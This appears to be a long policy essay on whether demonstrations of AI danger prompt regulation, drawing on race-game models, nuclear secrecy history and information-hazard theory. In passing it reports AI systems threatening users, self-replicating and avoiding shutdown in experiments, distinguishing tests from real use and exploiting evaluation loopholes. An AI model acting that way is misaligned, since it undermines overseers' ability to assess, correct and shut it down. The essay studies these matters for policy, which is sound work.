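People can watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it was a warning. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. A commenter on *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who concluded from the reaction that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible had happened, so anyone who wasn't already worried could see this as a minor bug that engineers would soon fix. Microsoft patched the problem. Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on how the behaviour came about, so outside researchers had little chance to settle the argument.

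Even people who accept a result may keep much the same view. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI sceptics and people worried about AI which future events would change their minds most. A leading candidate was an independent group finding that AI systems could replicate themselves and avoid shutdown. This would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. The odds would have risen tenfold, but the sceptics started so low that they would still have been about 99 percent sure it wouldn't happen.

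In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI disaster that people survive will tend to involve a fairly weak system. Observers can then blame something other than AI in general. Oliver Habryka, replying to Soares in 2022, predicted, for example, that people would say the company's chief executive was evil.

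Repetition makes warnings easier to ignore. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses the term "frog boiling" for people getting used to a new normal without a moment that makes them stop. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had found heat damage to booster seals after earlier shuttle flights. But the shuttles kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance.

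Some loss of alarm is reasonable when years pass without harm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause visible harm in one year out of five. After five years without visible harm, she should lower her estimate to about 25 percent. But if a dangerous technology would cause visible harm in only one year out of fifty, she should lower it only to about 47 percent. Someone who relaxes after a run of harmless demonstrations may be treating a rare danger as a frequent one.

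Opponents can also dismiss a demonstration as staged or self-promoting. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics accused the company of hype. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. AI companies have trouble answering this charge because they sell models, and a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Researchers who raise money by warning of danger face a milder version of the same charge.

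Every demonstration is staged in one sense, so the important question is whether the staging produced the result. A critic can test this by repeating the experiment with a less favourable set-up, but not by pointing to the demonstrator's motives.

People who believe a demonstration may still have no plan ready to adopt. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay whose writer expects warnings to be ambiguous, argues that almost no one is planning how to respond to them. Barnett and Scher worry that people will respond to an emergency with shallow, narrow fixes. For example, a company might train a model not to repeat one particular escape attempt without addressing whatever made it try.

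Meanwhile the public loses interest. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people discover a problem with alarm, expect a quick solution, learn what it would require and turn to something else. This may be one reason Nohrstedt and colleagues found no link between disasters and better policy scores. Campaigners often allow six to ten years for a significant reform, according to one reply to Soares. If public interest lasts one year and a law takes six, a demonstration will help most when campaigners have already done five years of work.

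### When a demonstration becomes the required proof

A demonstration could also make regulation harder by raising the standard of proof. After seeing one danger demonstrated, lawmakers may want a demonstration of every other danger before they regulate it. Opponents of a rule can then cite the lack of a demonstration as a reason to wait.

Lawmakers already ask for evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

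Casper and colleagues compare such statements with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Today's statements closely resemble these, but that doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong, because people also ask for more evidence when a danger is imaginary.

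Casper and colleagues make a better argument, about who controls the evidence. AI companies decide what to disclose about their own systems. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. Many researchers have industry funding, and researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others. Nobody can measure a kind of accident that has never happened. If only a demonstration counts as proof, the companies that a rule would bind will control much of what is needed to produce one. And if Soares and Yudkowsky are right that a superintelligence would give no warning, nobody could safely demonstrate the danger they fear most.

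Failed demonstrations cause a different problem, because people can mistake them for proof that AI lacks a capability it has. The best model in Palisade's self-replication experiment succeeded in 33 percent of its runs. At that rate, a tester who tried once would have seen a failure about two times in three, and one who tried five times would still have had about a 13 percent chance of seeing only failures, if the runs were independent.

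Repeating a test won't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test fails to find it. She should lower her estimate to about 4 percent if the test would catch the capability 90 percent of the time, but only to about 20 percent if it would catch it 40 percent of the time. She can't tell which estimate to use from a press release that says only "no dangerous capability found."

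Bengio and colleagues describe the choice facing governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. They take no position on which error is worse.

Those who prefer to wait before regulating have a serious case. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, an investor, wants policymakers to first understand the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

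Let p be the chance that a danger is real, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth adopting when

p × e × H > C

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a rule to regulate it would cost $10 billion. If the rule would prevent half of the harm, its expected benefit is $50 billion, five times its cost. If it would prevent 1 percent, the expected benefit is $1 billion and the rule wastes money. Advocates of regulation mostly argue about the probability and size of the harm, but without evidence of how a danger would arise, nobody can say much about what share of the harm a rule would prevent.

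A demonstration can also mislead lawmakers about these quantities. In the saccharin case, scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the rats' tumours didn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the warning labels in 2000.

Casper and colleagues accept part of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. They argue that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to quickly adopt process rules such as registration, incident reports and independent risk assessments, because these produce the missing evidence. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments, the measure that would most help outsiders find a dangerous capability.

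Casper and colleagues call the burden of occasional unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the risks AI poses to society. This argument moves too quickly, because their opponents doubt both that the risks are so large and that paperwork would reveal them. But process rules do have a low C, and what they reveal will improve everyone's estimates of p and e. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of Bommasani's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't affect whether the article's argument is sound.

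The two camps have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group asked in the journal *Science* how policy could speed up the production of evidence, much as Casper and colleagues had wanted. They still differ over rules that limit what companies may build or release. Demanding strong evidence for such rules is reasonable if lawmakers will accept evidence short of a completed demonstration, such as near misses and partial results, and if somebody outside the companies has a right to look for it.

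## When does a demonstration speed up a race?

A demonstration that convinces lawmakers a technology is dangerous can also convince a rival that the technology works. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion trying to build a weapon that would be worth $50 billion to it. If it puts the chance of success at 10 percent, the project's expected value is $5 billion, less than the cost, and it should stay out. If another state then tests such a weapon and the estimate rises to 60 percent, the expected value is $30 billion and it should start building. The Soviet Union already had a small bomb project in August 1945 and greatly expanded it after Hiroshima.

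A demonstration also reveals who is ahead, which can matter even when everyone already knows that the technology is feasible. Before Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other was working on a satellite. But the US government underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he gave new priority to the delayed American programme, and the first US satellite reached orbit less than four months later. By the mid-1960s the United States was spending over 4 percent of its federal budget on its new space agency, NASA. Sputnik was harmless, but the rocket that launched it was a version of an intercontinental missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

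In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of reasoning. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward.

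DeepSeek released R1 as a product and was not trying to demonstrate a danger, but the release showed American developers that their lead was smaller than many had thought. Its effect on regulation is harder to establish. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January, the day R1 came out, and signed a replacement three days later, before the markets had reacted. R1 is therefore unlikely to have caused the removal of the old safeguards, though it may have made it harder to argue for new ones.

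### What a leader does when it learns its lead

Several researchers have built mathematical models of how such news affects the risks that rivals take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

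A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

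s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

Suppose two bitter rivals, with e = 1, have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.9. The leader would then cut its own precautions to get back in front, and both teams would keep cutting until the leader's safety reached 0.1. They stop there because the second team could now draw level only by taking no precautions, which makes a disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 90 percent chance of disaster. If the second team's capability is only 0.2, the lead is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

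If each team knew only its own capability, then with two teams and e = 1, each would set its safety at half its capability in equilibrium. The same leader, with a capability of 1.0, would run a 50 percent risk of disaster. A demonstration that reveals a narrow lead raises that risk to 90 percent, and one that reveals a wide lead lowers it to 20 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities the teams might have. They assume that every capability between 0 and some maximum is equally likely. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

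| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, because it might have won anyway and would then have to live with a less safe AI. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones start to cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When all teams' capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if a rival is close behind. With fierce rivals and a wide range of capabilities, close races cause more danger than weak winners do, so publicity increases the danger, though the second row shows that it can also reduce it.

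In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were nearly in the state of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. A convincing demonstration ends that ignorance and may also attract new competitors. Under full information and the assumptions in the table's first row, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

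The model is much simpler than a real race. In the model, everyone learns everything at once, whereas a real demonstration usually reveals something about one team, often its best result rather than its typical one. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny advantage worth a great deal of risk.

### When luck decides the winner

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up for two states but let luck affect the result. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the chance that the first state wins is

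exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead on this score wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 20. As m approaches infinity, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as it is in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

In this model, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous above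 that. When luck plays a large part, two close rivals gain little by reducing precautions, so both become more careful. When each state knows only its own strength, a weak one may still gamble because it does not know that its rival is too far ahead to catch.

An early demonstration seems safer than a late one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races are less decisive at the start, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and a small advantage in resources could produce a predictable lead in time.

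Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases fit the model less neatly than they suggest. They treat Sputnik as publicity that showed two close rivals how close they were. Their example of private information is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles and the US Air Force believed his country was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength. But they also report that the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead. Perhaps programmes are hard to stop once they have budgets and factories, or perhaps a model of who invents something first is a poor guide to how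 many copies of it states will build.

The missile race also shows that a demonstration can mislead. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, which made it easier to believe that it had hundreds of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't, as a case where knowing the size of the gap kept states out of a race. Those countries knew they were far behind, as the model requires. But they could also expect help with civilian nuclear power if they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and strong international retaliation if they built a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the gap itself contributed.

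Another model suggests that a race can become less dangerous when the state behind catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that gain knowledge over time and choose when to use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is weak, that state waits unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it may use the technology early because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if it draws level. A demonstration that shows a capable enemy it is losing could therefore be more dangerous than one that shows it is level.

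### Why a bigger disaster may not slow anyone down

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, Tan (2026) argues that even a very frightening demonstration may not persuade everyone to stop, although many people hope it would. He models two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

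Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and π the chance that the AI is safe. If it isn't safe, both states suffer a loss of D. The first state to deploy is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of any prize. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead or follow finds that it cancels out:

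leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 1, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the prize is worth 8. If D is 10, leading is worth −2 and following is worth −5. If D is 100, leading is worth −47 and following is worth −50. The increase in D makes both outcomes far worse, but leading is still better by 3.

With these figures, a state prefers leading to following whenever the prize is worth more than 2, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12 when D is 10, or more than 102 when D is 100. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because a state there will race towards something it expects to be bad for itself. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize was worth 22 when D is 10.

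Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would do little by itself to slow the race, because it would mainly persuade each state that D is larger. It could speed the race up if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Leading then also keeps the more dangerous AI out of use, and this benefit grows with D. Suppose a state puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 45. If D is 10, the prize needs to be worth only 1 for the state to deploy, instead of 2. If D is 20, the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

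Tan's argument leaves out another lesson that people may draw from a demonstration, which is that AI systems evade their developers' control. Such evidence may lower π without changing D, and π doesn't cancel out. If the estimated chance of safety falls from 50 to 25 percent for both states, the prize has to be worth 4 before a state would rather lead than follow. This would stop a race for a prize worth 3, but not for one worth 8, let alone for the global dominance that Tan has in mind.

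The cancellation also requires a state to be certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys, and suppose that both states get zero if neither does. With a prize of 8 and D at 10, waiting is worth −5q and deploying is worth −2, so a state should wait if q is below 40 percent. If D is 100, waiting is worth −50q and deploying is worth −47, so it should wait if q is below 94 percent. Unless the rival is almost certain to deploy, a bigger disaster is a much stronger reason to wait.

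Tan mentions a RAND model in which restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that RAND's model describes states deciding whether to start a race, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That is a fair distinction, but states can revise this assumption. Tan himself says that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was still far from deploying. He expects the danger to return near the end, when the trailing state sees that it is about to lose and deploys an unsafe system in self-defence. A demonstration at that stage could trigger this final rush to deploy.

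### How liability would change the decision

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes that a developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying an AI system, and lose the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be collected beforehand because the worst disasters would leave nobody to collect it.

In his equations the leader simply faces an extra loss, P, if the AI turns out to be unsafe. With no sharing of the prize, a state then prefers to lead only when

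V > (I + (1 − π)P) / π

In the example where D is 10, a penalty of 4 raises the threshold from 2 to 6. A penalty of 20, twice D, raises it to 22, the level at which the planner would deploy. Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He argues that smaller deposits would still help, and that they suit serious accidents people could survive, such as a power grid failure.

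Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure to go first. In the same example, reaching the planner's threshold requires giving the follower about 45 percent of the prize. A company might accept such a rule from its own government, but a state that expected to dominate the world would have to trust its rival to hand over nearly half the prize, or be able to force it to.

Even in Tan's model, a demonstration can slow the race if it leads a legislature to adopt liability rules. A demonstration that doesn't change anyone's incentives may have little effect. The model is therefore a better argument for having rules ready than against making demonstrations.

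### Where the assumptions fail

The models' results depend heavily on how much a state loses by coming second. Tan assumes that the first state to build AGI will dominate the other in every field, partly because AI systems would design better successors and widen the lead. If a follower could still expect 40 percent of the prize, the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 10, and neither state would rush for a prize worth 8. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He infers that an advantage gained by sacrificing safety won't last. But a shrinking gap also means a closer race, which is more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. We also can't tell from past gaps whether a system that greatly speeds up AI research would give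 its owner a more lasting lead.

The models also assume that a disaster strikes everyone. This fits an AI that escapes all human control or an engineered pandemic, but most accidents hurt some people far more than others. If only the leader suffered the disaster in Tan's example, a state wouldn't choose to lead until the prize was worth 12, and that threshold would rise with D. Demonstrations should therefore slow a race more when they reveal a danger to the developer, such as an AI system that corrupts its owner's data or leaks its secrets. The cancellation argument applies best to the most frightening demonstrations, which suggest that everyone might die.

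All these results describe rivals who can't bind one another. States often can't, though Armstrong and colleagues note that rivals could agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium predicts, and could lower enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects. For companies in the same country, one legislature can impose the same deposit or test on all of them. A demonstration that would only make two hostile governments more suspicious might still help one government regulate the companies in its own country. But lawmakers may refuse to regulate if they believe that foreign companies will overtake their own.

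### Does talk of an arms race weaken regulation?

Abiri argues against that belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a country should remove any safeguard that might slow its developers, win the race and deal with the risks afterwards. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

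Companies use the same argument. When the US government asked for advice on its AI plans in 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked the government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation.

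Abiri sees a similar but weaker pattern in China, where President Xi has told officials to take the high ground in critical AI technologies. In 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release, but they kept strict content rules, security assessments and mandatory algorithm registration. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

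The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but he worried that governments that believed they were in one would cut corners on testing.

The models help explain how such a belief could make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.4 ahead faces a 20 percent risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 and a 60 percent risk if it is 1. A politician who presents a rival's demonstration as a threat to the nation's survival raises enmity. In the extension of Tan's model, a state should wait if it sees a reasonable chance that its rival will wait too. Officials who keep insisting that the rival will never stop push q, the estimated chance that it will go ahead, towards 100 percent. If the rival's officials hear these claims, they have a reason to respond in the same way.

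Evidence of danger can even be used to argue for moving faster. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" from AI within two to three years, and argued in the same testimony that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. His argument resembles the reasoning of the state Tan describes, which deploys first because it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. A lawmaker who accepts both of Amodei's claims could respond to an alarming demonstration by helping American developers move faster.

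Abiri shows convincingly that politicians and companies use the race as an argument against regulation. It is less clear how often the argument changes the outcome, since companies have commercial reasons to oppose regulation and would presumably find other arguments. Abiri calls the argument "nearly irresistible", but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House had passed the ban, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China.

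Abiri also disputes that rules slow developers much. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is reassuring about registration or incident reports, which take little time. It is less relevant to a rule that delays the release of a new model by six months, which would hurt a company whose rivals are two months behind.

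People who believe in the race still support some rules. In the same 2025 consultation, Anthropic asked the US government to develop the ability to quickly test any powerful AI system for national security risks. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. A demonstration that alarms politicians about a foreign rival may therefore strengthen the case for export controls, protection against theft and government testing, but weaken the case for rules that would make domestic developers wait.

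## When does a demonstration cause secrecy or spread the capability?

A demonstration can also reach people who were not competing to develop the technology. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that he and his allies had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist recovered the memo from a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell.

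The philosopher Bostrom (2011) would call this an attention hazard. His paper *Information Hazards* classifies the risks that arise from the spread of true information, and it helps to separate three things that a demonstration reveals: that a feat is possible, that it deserves attention, and how to do it.

Knowing that a feat is possible can be enough for a capable imitator to reproduce it. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard and gives the fission bomb as an example, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details from the idea alone.

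Drawing attention to a technology can help people who want to do harm even when every relevant fact is already public, because they have to choose which technology to pursue. Suppose a group has 20 options, only one of which would work for it, and needs six months to test each. If it searches at random, it should expect to take a little over five years. A demonstration that points to the right technology cuts this to six months. Even a ban can draw this kind of attention. Shiro Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme, reportedly argued that such weapons must be effective if states had bothered to outlaw them in 1925.

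Bostrom calls the details of how to create a dangerous capability, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. A demonstrator who withholds the method protects only these details. The audience still learns that the feat is possible and worth pursuing, so the later dispute over publishing the methods of the H5N1 bird flu experiments could settle only part of the problem.

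Withholding the method gives more protection when the method is hard to work out, even for a rival who knows the capability is possible. If that rival would need four years to copy the capability without the method and one year with it, withholding the method gains three years. But if the method is a clever prompt for an AI model that anyone can download, withholding it may gain only a few hours.

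Cancelling the demonstration may not prevent the spread either. Bostrom suggests that military secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country gets, so its lead is perhaps limited to about one generation of weapons. In that case, building the next generation early would mostly help its rivals get those weapons sooner. He doesn't estimate how common or serious such harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his typology can't settle whether a researcher should publish.

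### The physicists who stopped publishing

In early 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep such results secret.

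Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's groups soon found the extra neutrons and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Joliot's team had found them too, but published in *Nature* in March and followed in April with an estimate of how many there were. The Americans then gave up and published as well. Within days of the April paper, German scientists were writing to their government about uranium's military potential. Szilard's plan failed because it needed every leading laboratory to agree.

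A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, worked better. By then Europe was at war, and the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back sensitive ones. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and found that it absorbed too many. The German project came to depend instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which saboteurs later attacked. Secrecy can protect this kind of detail, but the German project also lacked money and political support, so it is hard to say how much the missing paper slowed it.

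Silence was less effective at hiding the bomb project itself. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work and noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. Bostrom warns of this risk, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Soviet spies were already reporting on the British project, though, so Stalin didn't depend on Flerov's inference.

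### A law that made knowledge secret

After the war, the United States made nuclear secrecy a legal requirement instead of a voluntary practice. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissionable material under the control of a civilian commission. It also defined "restricted data" as all information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission released it. This information was secret without anyone having to classify it, so lawyers later described it as "born secret". The Act allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the country.

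The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was regulation of the strongest kind on the five-step scale, and it became law within a year of Hiroshima. The Bikini tests can't explain much of this, because the Senate had approved the bill before the first of them. Hiroshima had made some law on atomic energy almost inevitable, but news in early 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped those who wanted the law to stress secrecy.

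The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government firm control over private use of nuclear technology, but shut out most people who could have questioned how the government used it. In 1949 Brien McMahon, the senator who had sponsored the Act, complained that Congress was voting on defence without knowing how many bombs the country had. The Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own. They had other reasons, including prestige, but the Act gave them one more, even though it was meant to keep the bomb from spreading.

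A demonstration can lead to a strict, enforced secrecy rule that makes later regulation harder. A legislature can't easily limit a stockpile whose size it doesn't know.

### Why states show some weapons and hide others

States don't hide all their military capabilities. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines capabilities that work only while the adversary doesn't know about them. A state gets no political benefit from such a capability while rivals don't know it exists, but revealing it may prompt them to find a countermeasure.

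Their answer is that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with another that does the same job, and when they doubt that the adversary can respond effectively. A simple sum shows why. Let G be the political gain from revealing the capability, c the chance that the adversary then finds a countermeasure, and L what the state loses if it does. Revealing pays when

G > c × L

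If a state would gain 10 (G) by revealing a capability but has a 50 percent chance (c) of losing 50 (L) as a result, the expected loss is 25. That exceeds the gain, so the state should stay silent. If c is only 10 percent, the expected loss is 5 and the state should reveal the capability. It should also reveal it if c stays at 50 percent but a substitute reduces L to 15, because the expected loss is then 7.5.

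Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may want a countermeasure race. Concealment delays a rival's response, but partial disclosure can lead the rival to spend heavily on defences against a capability it only partly understands. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the further risk that the technology itself spreads.

If Green and Long are right, the weapons that states demonstrate are a misleading sample of the weapons they have. Regulators and rivals will tend to see those that are hard to counter or easy to replace. A flaw in widely used software is the opposite, because the software's maker can fix the flaw once someone demonstrates it. A government that relies on such flaws therefore has reason to avoid demonstrating them and to oppose rules that would require it to disclose them.

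### When inspection is itself a threat

A treaty could replace guesses about rivals with inspections, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this often fails because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they may learn where its forces are and how to destroy them. A state that expects this will refuse the deal even if it would be willing to give up the weapons.

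Suppose inspectors need access to 60 percent of a country's military sites to catch cheating reliably, while access to more than 40 percent would leave the country open to attack. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, so they keep arming, though both would prefer not to. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

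A state that has given up a dangerous capability may be unable to prove it safely, which leads its rivals to assume it still has the capability. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it did much of this without inspectors present and went on obstructing them for years. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspections. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on the officials who protected him. But his secrecy helped convince the United States that he still had the weapons, and it invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

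The trade-off eases when inspectors can see the banned thing and little else. From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which made it much easier for them to limit their missiles in 1972. AI is harder to inspect this way, because inspectors can't see a model's capabilities from outside a data centre, and an inspector with full access to the model could copy it. An agreement on AI would be easier to verify if it limited something countable, such as the number of specialised chips in use, or if both sides trusted a test that revealed only whether a system had passed.

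### When secrecy gives defenders time

Secrecy can also make people safer if somebody uses the time to fix the problem. Suppose a newly discovered weakness takes defenders 60 days to repair. If the discoverer publishes everything, attackers might need 5 days to exploit it, which leaves 55 days of exposure. If the discoverer announces only that the weakness exists, attackers might take 40 days to find it, which leaves 20 days of exposure. If only the defenders know, and nobody leaks, there may be no exposure. Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 partly for this reason.

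The benefit disappears if there is no repair or nobody is working on one. Keeping a dangerous pathogen's design secret for ten years helps much more if someone spends those years on a vaccine. It also helps to warn regulators confidentially, because an agency with the power to act can then make a rule, which it can't do if the secret stays inside a company.

### What a redacted report leaves out

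AI companies now publish reports on the dangers of their own systems with some text redacted. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The company's technical staff can read the full version, and Anthropic promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

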